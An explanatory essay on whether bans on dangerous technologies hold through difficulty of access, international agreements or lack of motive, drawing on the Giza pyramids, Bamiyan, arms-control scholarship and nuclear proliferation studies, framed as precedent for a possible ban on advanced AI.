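# Are bans on dangerous technologies upheld by difficulty of access or by international agreement?

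## The pyramid argument and what is in dispute

Governments have banned several technologies because of the harm they could do. Treaties forbid biological and chemical weapons, forbid most states to build nuclear weapons, and forbid every member state to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Some of these bans have lasted for decades with almost no known violations, and others have survived serious ones. Researchers disagree about why the bans last. One explanation is that the banned technology is hard to make or obtain, so the ban itself prevents little. Another is that treaties, inspections and penalties hold back states that could otherwise go ahead. A third is that almost nobody wanted the technology. The disagreement matters now because some researchers want an international ban on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the older bans are the obvious precedents.

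A short exchange on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, contains most of the dispute. A user, TsviBT, posted a list of things "successfully-so-far banned before being done", including human cloning, nuclear weapons on the seabed, mining in Antarctica, military bases on the Moon, nuclear weapons in space and, with a caveat, lasers that blind soldiers. TsviBT described the research behind the list as very shallow and warned that the ban on cloning might not last.

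A commenter replied that, as in detective stories, a crime takes means, motive and opportunity, and that each entry on the list probably lacked at least one of them. A military base on the Moon, for instance, would need enormous resources and a space programme that already made regular lunar visits. The cost also weakens the motive, since a more expensive project has to promise a larger return. The commenter added that a ban on destroying the Pyramids of Giza would be very easy to keep, because pulling down even a small one is "a difficult and thankless task" that nobody had attempted in over 800 years. Similarly, adults could easily ban 15-year-old boys from using a rotary phone if the boys cannot find one, but could never ban them from telling toilet jokes. The underlying question was how many of the listed bans had held once the technology became viable or profitable.

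TsviBT accepted that some entries lacked one of the three elements but thought several had them all. For example, manufacturers had blinding lasers on sale before states banned them. TsviBT also argued that if "opportunity" means a chance to act unobserved, international agreements can remove it. Another participant, River, countered that the treaties on orbital missiles were made only because the generals had no use for such missiles. TsviBT conceded that a proper study might find that nothing remotely like a pre-emptive ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) had ever happened.

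### The attempt on Menkaure's pyramid

The pyramid comparison was half a joke, but people have tried to demolish a pyramid. In 1196 al-Aziz Uthman, sultan of Egypt and a son of Saladin, sent stonecutters and soldiers to demolish the pyramid of Menkaure, the smallest of the three large Giza pyramids. The scholar Abd al-Latif al-Baghdadi watched them work, and *Operations carried on at the Pyramids of Gizeh in 1837* (Howard-Vyse, 1841) includes his account in English. The men forced out one or two stones a day with levers and wedges and lowered them with ropes. Each block sank so deep into the sand that they had to split it before they could carry the pieces away. After eight months they had run out of money and gave up. At that pace they cannot have removed many more than 500 stones. Abd al-Latif remarked that the heap of rubble made it look as if the whole pyramid had been demolished, but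 the pyramid itself was damaged on only one side.

The sultan's motive is less clear. An answer on the history forum AskHistorians, which the blog *The happiest place on earth* reposted in 2023, gives two versions, both from the fifteenth-century historian al-Maqrizi. In one, a foreigner persuaded the sultan that treasure lay under the pyramid. In the other, the sultan wanted stone for the walls of Damietta, a port in the Nile delta. He planned to take it from the two largest pyramids, but chose the smallest after his advisers told him that the work would be vast and the stones of little use. The answer suggests that the stone was more likely meant for the walls of Cairo. It also says the sources are so odd that the whole story would be doubtful if the gash were not still visible.

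The advisers' objection contains two separate claims, and so does the commenter's phrase. "Difficult" is about access. "Thankless" is about motive.

Difficulty is the better explanation for the twelfth century, because the small and large pyramids at Giza can be compared. Saladin had already destroyed some of the smaller ones and used the stone for the Citadel of Cairo, according to the AskHistorians answer. Within a generation, the same dynasty wanted stone from the plateau again. No known rule protected any of the pyramids, but builders managed to take apart only the small ones. The outer facing of the large pyramids was easier to reach than the core, and it fared worse. The French scholar Silvestre de Sacy, in a note that Howard-Vyse reprinted, mentions pieces of it serving as lintels, thresholds and door-posts around Giza. The tenth-century geographer Ibn Hawqal told of an Abbasid prince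 who resolved to take down the two largest pyramids but found that the entire tribute of Egypt, more than four million dinars, would not cover the cost.

None of this explains why the pyramids are still there. The Great Pyramid contains roughly six million tonnes of stone, and the largest open-pit mines move that much rock in a few weeks, so a modern state could demolish the pyramids if it wanted to. Egypt doesn't want to, because they bring in tourist income and are a source of national pride, which makes them worth far more standing than as rubble. Egyptian law also protects them, but it has little to prevent because hardly anyone wants to demolish them.

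Menkaure's pyramid was again at issue in early 2024, when public opinion stopped a renovation. Egypt had announced the project, and workers with a crane had already begun moving granite blocks that lay around the base. Smithsonian magazine's *Egypt Halts Controversial Plans to Renovate Ancient Pyramid* reports that the government scrapped the project within weeks, after an international outcry. Since the aim was restoration, the episode is weak evidence of how well outside pressure would work against somebody determined to destroy the pyramid.

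### Bamiyan and Timbuktu

Afghanistan provides that case. The Buddhas of Bamiyan were two statues, the taller about 55 metres high, that Buddhist carvers had cut into a cliff about 1,400 years earlier. The Taliban captured the valley in 1998. In 1999 their leader, Mullah Omar, ordered his followers to preserve the statues, partly because foreign tourism might one day bring in money. In February 2001 he reversed himself, and the following month his men destroyed both statues with artillery and explosives, which took them weeks. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, and many governments, including Muslim ones, had pleaded with them to stop.

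The Taliban had access to explosives in both 1999 and 2001, and foreign opinion supported the international norm against demolishing the Bamiyan Buddhas in both years. The Taliban destroyed the statues in 2001 after its leadership changed its view of what it stood to gain, for reasons historians still debate.

The mausoleums of Muslim saints in Timbuktu, in northern Mali, had scarcely any physical protection. They were built largely of earth, and men with pickaxes could break them up. They were on UNESCO's World Heritage List and the laws of war forbade attacking them, but Ansar Dine, an Islamist armed group that had seized the city, attacked them in 2012. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, who had helped direct the destruction, of the war crime of attacking historic and religious buildings. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to nine years in prison.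 By then local masons had rebuilt the mausoleums. The conviction may deter other armed groups, but there is no known case in which it has saved a shrine.

### Holding and enforcing

These cases show that a ban can hold without being enforced, and be enforced without having held. A ban *holds* when nobody breaks it. *Enforcement* is action that stops a violation or penalizes it. The ban on wrecking the pyramids holds with almost no enforcement, while at Timbuktu the ban failed and a court enforced it afterwards. We therefore learn little about what treaties accomplish by counting unbroken bans, because the count includes bans that nobody wanted to break as well as those that restrained someone.

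People may even obey a ban that does not exist. For centuries, inventors and investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Matthijs Maas, who writes on the law and governance of AI, gives this example in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or gave up. No official enforced a ban, and the machines were presumably no harder to build in England than elsewhere.

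An *access barrier* is anything that makes a banned thing hard to make or obtain, such as cost, rare materials or missing skill. A *natural barrier*, such as the bulk of a pyramid, comes from physics, cost or skill and would exist without any rule. An *imposed barrier* is one that policy creates. The boys in the commenter's example face a natural barrier if they cannot find a rotary phone because factories stopped making them long ago, and an equally effective imposed barrier if their parents have locked the phone in a cupboard.

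Difficulty of access can itself result from international agreement, so the two explanations overlap. Suppose that the few countries able to make some essential piece of nuclear equipment agree not to sell it to a state that might build a bomb. Engineers in that state will find the project very difficult, and an observer who looks only at their workshop will conclude that bombs are hard to build, even though the difficulty is partly due to the agreement. TsviBT's point about removing the opportunity applies here, since states can remove it by cutting off supply as well as by monitoring.

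From here on, an *international agreement* means a treaty or other commitment between states, with or without inspections. *Verification* means the methods the parties use to check whether the others are keeping it. Verification is separate from enforcement. An inspector who finds a hidden laboratory has verified a breach, but somebody still has to shut the laboratory or penalize its owner.

The three main weapons treaties differ in whether they provide for inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses site visits and material accounting, together called safeguards, to check that those other members keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The Biological Weapons Convention,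 in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but has no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects members' military and industrial sites.

### Whether anybody wanted it

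*Motive* is the value that a state or group expects from having the banned thing. It is harder to observe than price or treaty membership, so it is easy to misuse as an explanation. If the only evidence that generals did not want a weapon is that they never deployed it, then saying they did not want it does not explain why they never deployed it. Independent evidence of motive has to come from budgets, prototypes, internal arguments and what the state bought instead.

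Maas thinks that when a state drops a promising technology, later writers tend to assume, wrongly, that it never would have worked and that the state would have raced for it if it could have. His long list of abandoned technologies includes radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. It also includes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which was never built, and nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dropped because of worries about risk and cost. Maas suspects that there are many more such cases, since abandoned projects leave few records.

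He finds that the causes were mixed. In some cases the people in charge judged the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others they fell out among themselves or their government collapsed into instability. He finds that real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure led to restraint in only "a few cases". This is enough to refute the claim that difficulty explains every case. It gives modest support to the case for treaties, but he was looking for examples of restraint and did not compare them with the technologies that states went on to build.

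A second collection, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, addresses the motive question directly by listing cases in which somebody seemingly had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The research group has investigated three of them. It estimates the forgone value of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and that of nuclear power in some countries at one to ten billion dollars a year. It also estimates that not running trials that test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers lost one to ten trillion dollars and 100,000 to a million lives during COVID-19. Lack of value does not explain these cases, and the group's explanations do not depend on technical difficulty either.

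However, the restraint in these cases did not depend on treaties. AI Impacts attributes it to opposition from scientists and environmental groups, local protests that grew into national movements, and the lopsided incentives of ethics boards. The sums also measure what the world might gain, while an actor's motive depends on what it expects to gain itself. A board that approves a risky vaccine trial takes the blame if a volunteer dies, but receives almost none of the trillions if the vaccine arrives early. The board gives up little by holding back, so its restraint may be a poor guide to how a state would act if it believed its rival was about to acquire a decisive weapon.

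### A test that uses changes over time

The commenter's question about what happens once a technology becomes viable suggests half of a test, which is to examine periods when access became easier but the agreement stayed the same. If states then started to build the technology, difficulty of access had been the main restraint. If they did not, either the agreement or a lack of motive held them back, and deciding which requires evidence about what those states wanted. The other half is to examine cases where an agreement began, lapsed, gained inspectors or lost a member while the technology remained about as hard to obtain, and to see whether states' behaviour changed too.

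The survival of the pyramids does not show that the law protected them. Demolition has become enormously easier since 1196, but the pyramids' value as monuments has also grown. The effect of weapons treaties is similarly hard to establish. A government that leaves a treaty may have already decided that it wants the weapon, in which case that decision led to both the exit and the weapons programme. Governments that join may never have wanted the weapon, so the treaty may be credited with restraint they would have shown anyway, a problem known as the selection effect. The effect of an export ban is even harder to isolate, because the rule and the shortage begin at the same time. A useful comparison is with buyers and goods that the ban does not cover.

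## How difficulty, agreement and motive combine in theory

Consider a government deciding whether to break a ban. Let V be the value it expects from having the banned thing, C the cost of getting it, p the chance that other states detect the breach, and S the penalty it suffers if they do. Breaking the ban pays when

V − C − pS > 0

Economists use much the same calculation to explain ordinary crime. Here C is the access barrier, V is the motive, and pS is what an agreement adds through verification (p) and enforcement (S). All the numbers that follow are invented to show how these terms interact and are not estimates for any real weapon.

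If V is 100 and C is 120, the government would lose 20 by going ahead even if nobody were watching, so the treaty isn't needed to stop it. If its engineers then find a method that reduces C to 20, cheating is worth 80 before any penalty. With S at 160, the ban still holds as long as p is above 0.5, because the expected penalty is then more than 80. With good inspectors and a p of 0.8, the expected penalty is 128 and the government holds back.

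But a cheaper method is often smaller and easier to hide, as gas centrifuges were compared with the much larger uranium enrichment plants they replaced. If the new method cuts p from 0.8 to 0.3, the expected penalty drops to 48 and cheating yields a net gain of 32. The ban then fails even though the treaty hasn't changed.

Other states could make the ban hold again without getting better at detecting cheating. They could use *supplier controls*, export rules coordinated among the states that make the goods a banned project needs. If these raise C from 20 to 60, cheating is no longer worthwhile. They could also reduce V. The government may want the weapon partly to avoid being without one if a rival builds it. If it can be confident that the rival is not building, V might fall from 100 to 60, which would also be enough to make cheating not worthwhile. If other states relied on the penalty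 alone, they would have to make a much larger change, raising S from 160 to more than 266.

| Situation | V | C | p | S | V − C − pS | Does the state build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly method, no treaty | 100 | 120 | – | – | −20 | No |
| Cheap method, easy to detect | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 160 | −48 | No |
| Cheap method, easy to hide | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 160 | 32 | Yes |
| Easy to hide, with supplier controls | 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 160 | −8 | No |
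| Easy to hide, with assurance about rivals | 60 | 20 | 0.3 | 160 | −8 | No |

The last row complicates the explanation that nobody wanted the weapon. A state may have little interest in a weapon because its neighbour has none, and may know this only because inspectors visit the neighbour regularly. The treaty is then partly responsible for the lack of interest. Because a state's interest depends on what its neighbours have, one discovered breach can also destroy a ban by raising V for all of the cheater's rivals.

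### What high compliance proves

In the first row of the table, states would comply perfectly with a treaty, but it would have no effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that much real compliance is like this. They accept that states mostly keep their agreements and that enforcement is rarely visible. But governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to be broken. High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties required little.

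They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

A treaty's *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues show why depth matters with a model of trade in which two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. The only punishment for cheating is that the other country raises its own tariffs again for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if the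 punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs and on an interest rate of 5 percent, but arms treaties should also need heavier punishments for cheating the more they require states to give up.

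Several Cold War agreements were shallow by this standard. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Such promises were easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, put real limits on the great powers' warships, and they often broke it. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

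Two later treaties are harder to explain away. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that built the weapons was disappearing. That is a fair point about START, signed in 1991. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, although Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy by then.

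### The case that states comply without threats

The 1996 article replied to a group of scholars that included Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that it is reasonable to assume that states tend to keep their commitments. They add that states often break rules for reasons other than calculated advantage, such as an ambiguous text or a government that lacks the means to carry it out. They therefore prefer consultation, technical help and transparency over punishment.

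They think nobody can measure the general level of compliance, so they treat both "states usually comply" and its rival, "states cheat whenever it suits them", as working assumptions rather than proven claims. This makes their position harder to refute, but nobody can cite it as evidence that a particular treaty restrained anyone.

Two facts in their footnotes show how little we can conclude from a compliance rate. Members of the international whaling convention fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The political scientist Robert Keohane searched two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become so inconvenient that the government seriously considered breaking it. The United States made more than 10,000 treaties and other agreements over roughly the same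 period. Chayes and Chayes could take this as a sign that keeping promises is routine, and Downs and colleagues could reply that nearly all of the promises were easy to keep.

Oil tankers provide better evidence, because the rules changed while the temptation to break them stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged several times the legal amount. After 1978 the rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost all owners installed them.

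Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention, whereas their opponents had cited the case as a success for openness. In the model, p and S both rose, because an inspector can see a ballast tank in harbour far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and the authorities can hold the ship there. The case is good evidence that a well-designed rule can change behaviour when the motive to cheat is strong, but it is a poor guide to weapons because no government can hold another government's laboratory as it can hold a ship in harbour.

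### What happens after detection

For weapons, S depends on whether other governments are willing to act. Downs and colleagues cite the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" to argue that openness matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) doubts that this reaction usually follows. It argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

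If that is right, even good inspections may not be enough. With the cheap method and p at 0.8, if there is only an even chance that anyone penalizes a known breach, the expected penalty falls from 128 to 64. That is less than the 80 the state would gain, so it builds.

Chayes and Chayes argue, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, that a high chance of discovery can deter cheating even if no sanctions follow, because someone who expects to be found out also expects to gain less. To put this in the model, assume that rivals who discover the project can respond in time to make the weapon worthless. The state then receives V only if it escapes detection, and with no penalty its expected gain is (1 − p)V − C. If V is 100 and C is 20, any p above 0.8 deters it. The argument works for weapons whose value depends on surprise or on a temporary lead. It works much less well for weapons such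 as a finished nuclear arsenal, which keeps most of its value after everyone knows about it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

If detection matters so much, states could admit more inspectors until cheating is no longer worthwhile, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain it, because a state that wanted to prove its good faith could open its territory.

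In their model, state B could arm, and state A watches it. B can try to arm in each period. Suppose first that there are no inspections, so that A relies on spies and satellites. A deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλG − k

Some letters differ from the paper's to avoid clashing with those used above. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the most that A can offer B for complying, which B loses if the cheating becomes known. G is how much better off B is when armed than when caught and punished, and δ is a discount for delay. The left side is therefore B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. R corresponds to S in the simpler model, except that the penalty here is the loss of a reward.

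Difficulty affects this condition through λ, the chance of success, as well as through the cost. Suppose there is no discounting and R is 30, G is 100 and k is 5, which are again invented numbers. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the deal works as long as A detects at least 7.4 percent of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, A must detect at least 37.5 percent. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a state skilled in nuclear technology to need closer watching than an unskilled one.

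Inspections raise τ, but they can also show A where B is weak. A deal therefore needs enough inspection for A to trust that B is complying, but not so much that A would rather exploit what its inspectors have seen than keep the deal. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspections also reveal too much about B's weaknesses, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

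In Coe and Vaynman's starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was then trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but he lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. In recordings captured later, he and his officials worry that giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide.

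Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The recordings are strong evidence for their claim about Iraq's motives. Their claim about the war is less certain, since a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to continue.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to find out quickly about any new one. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

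Downs and colleagues describe these same naval treaties as riddled with violations. The accounts differ mainly in which violations they cover. Foreign observers could count battleships but not weigh them, so excess tonnage went largely unnoticed, while the limits on numbers suppressed the naval race until the mid-1930s. A treaty can therefore prevent a 100 percent violation even when its verification is too weak to stop a 10 percent one.

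The INF negotiations show how the problem was solved in one case. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, and in the early 1980s the United States proposed to inspect any missile facility at any time. It then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections of its own factories on those terms. In the second round of talks, American negotiators asked for access to a single production site. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet leadership had come to suspect that its generals were objecting to inspections to hide waste and incompetence. The new procedure left more room for cheating than the original proposal, but both sides could accept it, and the treaty followed in 1987.

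### Telling military from civilian use

Aircraft factories were hard to control because they also had peaceful uses, as does almost every technology that states put into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), divide the problem into two parts. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on physical appearance, how each version is developed and deployed, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about unrelated matters in the process when integration is high.

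| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Best prospects. Example: long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many other uses** | Agreement possible if states limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence. Example: warships | Worst prospects. Example: cyber weapons |

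Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies, which gave 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. They rate 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. They place cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953 in the worst category. Of these, only biotechnology led to an agreement, which has no inspections.

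Rockets are the most useful of these episodes because they changed category. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the 1970s talks to better reconnaissance satellites. Jane Vaynman is an author of both papers, and the explanations are compatible, since satellite photographs are more useful when missiles and space rockets look different. But both changes happened within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

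The tally of 23 deserves some caution because Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves. Motor vehicles count as strong support, for example, although the data list no attempt to negotiate limits on them. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors partly because states would gain little from restricting them, and the same could be true of lorries. The study also covers whether states reached an agreement and what kind of monitoring it had, but not whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

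### Whether states want control at all

Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that much of the current debate about arms control concerns how adversaries could prove their compliance without exposing themselves to spies. That problem arises only if governments want a deal. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) therefore separate whether control is desirable from whether it is feasible in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*.

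Desirability is a weapon's military value set against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. States weigh their wish to keep the weapon against their wish to deny it to their enemies. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it in practice, whether they can check on one another, and how many must agree. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing failed because states could not comply with them in practice. States wanted restraint, but the rules allowed some uses and forbade others, and in wartime attacks spread from permitted targets to forbidden ones.

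Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor in whether a ban succeeds, and they say that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. This supports the view that motive largely determines whether bans hold. They argue that states also ban useful weapons. Most states have given up chemical weapons, even though these give an army an advantage by forcing its enemy to fight in masks and protective suits. They also find that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to its success, and that armies hold back in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

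The factors come from historical cases and are more a checklist than a tested theory. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when states show restraint in developing, deploying or using a weapon. This definition does not remove the selection effect.

### Why costly projects are easier to catch

C and p, which the simple model treats as separate numbers, often rise and fall together. A project that needs huge buildings, rare materials and years of work gives other states more to see and more time to see it. Capital ships were expensive and visible for the same reasons. Coe and Vaynman compare the two halves of a nuclear weapons programme. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large and few, and they make bomb material slowly. Turning that material into a weapon is a smaller job, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and pass off as testing ordinary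 explosives. A ban on making the material is therefore easier to verify than a ban on assembling the bomb.

Expense also makes inspections safer to accept. Vaynman and Volpe use the cost of each additional unit as one measure of integration, because cheap technologies spread into more military and civilian uses. Inspectors who visit an expensive, specialised plant learn little about the rest of the country. Expense also reduces the number of parties an agreement needs. Scharre and Lamberth point out that when only a handful of states can make a weapon, only those states have to agree.

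Verification can in turn make a project harder. A state that wants to hide a project from inspectors has to disperse, bury or disguise its equipment, which costs money and may make the technology work less well. In Vaynman and Volpe's example, disguising a metal warship as a merchant vessel required alterations that made it a worse warship. Supplier controls also have two effects, since they restrict access to goods and require buyers to reveal their interest by applying for an export licence.

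A technology can be too difficult for most states to develop and still be almost impossible to monitor in the few that have mastered it. When the hard part of a project is knowledge, a few experts in an ordinary laboratory may be doing something that hardly anyone else in the world could do, and satellites will not detect the work.

Where cost and visibility do fall together, a ban that fails when access gets easier is harder to interpret. Downs and colleagues remarked in 1996 that the nonproliferation regime was showing signs of fraying because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper. That could mean that cost had been the real restraint, or that the treaty had begun to matter just as violations became harder to detect. In the worked example, the treaty would have stopped the state at a cost of 20 if detection had stayed at 0.8. But somebody who saw the state hold back when C was 120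 and build when C was 20 would conclude that the treaty was worthless.

Comparisons over time are therefore most informative when either the difficulty of building a weapon or the ease of detecting it changes, but not both. A weapon might become cheap to build while its factories remain easy to spot, or states might get better at detecting a weapon that is no harder to build than before, as they did when reconnaissance satellites began to photograph missile silos.

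## What statistical studies of treaties show

Political scientists have tried to separate the effects of difficulty, treaties and motive by comparing nearly every country over several decades. Each observation is one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1975. Researchers record whether the country was working on nuclear weapons that year and factors that might explain this, such as its industry, foreign help, enemies, allies and membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A statistical model then estimates how the chance of a weapons programme changes with one of these factors when the others stay the same.

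The studies explain different outcomes. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided proliferation into three stages: exploring the option of nuclear weapons, pursuing them and acquiring them. Jo and Gartzke, in the 2006 codebook for their article *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, used two outcomes, having a weapons programme and having weapons. A study of acquisition alone cannot distinguish a government that never starts a programme from one that starts and fails, although only the second clearly had a motive.

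Researchers don't agree on when a country has acquired the bomb. Analysts traditionally dated it from the first nuclear test, but Hymans observes in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* that they have increasingly looked for a "significant quantity" of bomb material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Judged by its first test, Pakistan became a nuclear power in 1998, though many historians think it had assembled a weapon by 1990.

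### Industry and foreign help

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested whether *sensitive nuclear assistance* made countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He studied 156 countries between 1945 and 2000, a period in which nine countries acquired them. He defined sensitive assistance as another state's help with designing or building a weapon, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. Help with ordinary reactors did not count. A country that receives sensitive assistance can copy a proven design and learn from the supplier's past mistakes. For example, when China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working.

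The table shows what Kroenig's main model implies about the yearly risk that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them. The intervals, calculated from his standard errors, show which true values would fit the data reasonably well. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Characteristic | Risk compared with a similar country without it | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
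| Produces steel and can generate over 5,000 megawatts of electricity | 31 times | 14 to 66 |
| Has received sensitive nuclear assistance | 8 times | 2.3 to 28 |
| Has a long-running rivalry with another state | 11 times | 0.7 to 158 |
| Has a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state | 0.17 times | 0.02 to 1.3 |

Kroenig concludes that researchers should worry less about which states want nuclear weapons and more about which can make them. His estimates don't quite support this. Rivalry, a rough measure of motive, has a larger estimated effect than foreign help, but the estimate is very imprecise. Kroenig left rivalry out of his table of effect sizes because he included only the variables that were statistically significant in every version of the model, so its absence doesn't show that rivalry has a small effect.

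The estimate for foreign help also depends on very few cases. Of the nine countries that acquired weapons, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports that the result remains statistically significant if he drops any one of these three, but not if he drops two. Statisticians often recommend about ten events for every predictor in a model of this kind, and his full model has nine predictors and at most nine events.

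Kroenig also recorded assistance as a simple yes or no, so a little help counts as much as a great deal. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design. Egypt counts as a recipient too, because of French help with reprocessing in 1980, yet in his case histories Kroenig says Egypt failed because it could not get substantial help. His estimate for a typical recipient is therefore a poor guide to what a determined supplier can do.

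Another difficulty is that suppliers choose their customers. Countries that had received help were in a long-running rivalry in about 76 percent of their yearly observations, compared with 27 percent for other countries. Recipients were also much more likely to pass the industrial threshold. Kroenig used *matching* to account for these differences, pairing each observation of a recipient with a similar one from a country that had received no help. The two groups then had almost equal rates of rivalry and industrial capacity, and the estimated risk for recipients rose to about thirteen times that of the others.

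Matching can only balance factors the researcher has measured, however. A government that badly wants a bomb will look harder for suppliers and work harder at home, so its determination could explain both the help and the bomb. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the estimated effect of help fell from about eight times to about four. The fall may mean that motive accounted for part of the original figure, but with so few countries it could also be due to chance.

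### What the access results leave unexplained

The industrial threshold is a good explanation of why poor countries did not build nuclear weapons, but not of why most rich ones did not. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that dozens of states now have the money, scientists and technology, but few have built a weapon. In Kroenig's main model, the risk rises with income per person up to a point and then falls. These findings make sense if access determines which countries could build a bomb and something else determines which of them do.

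National wealth is not a reliable measure of access. Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, compared the economies of the countries that built a bomb and found that the largest was around a hundred times the size of the smallest. One country built a bomb with an annual output below $17 billion in 1990 dollars. A government can concentrate its resources on a single project, so a small economy can afford a bomb even if its average income suggests otherwise. This doesn't contradict the finding about industry, since a country may need a minimum of steel and electricity and gain little from having more.

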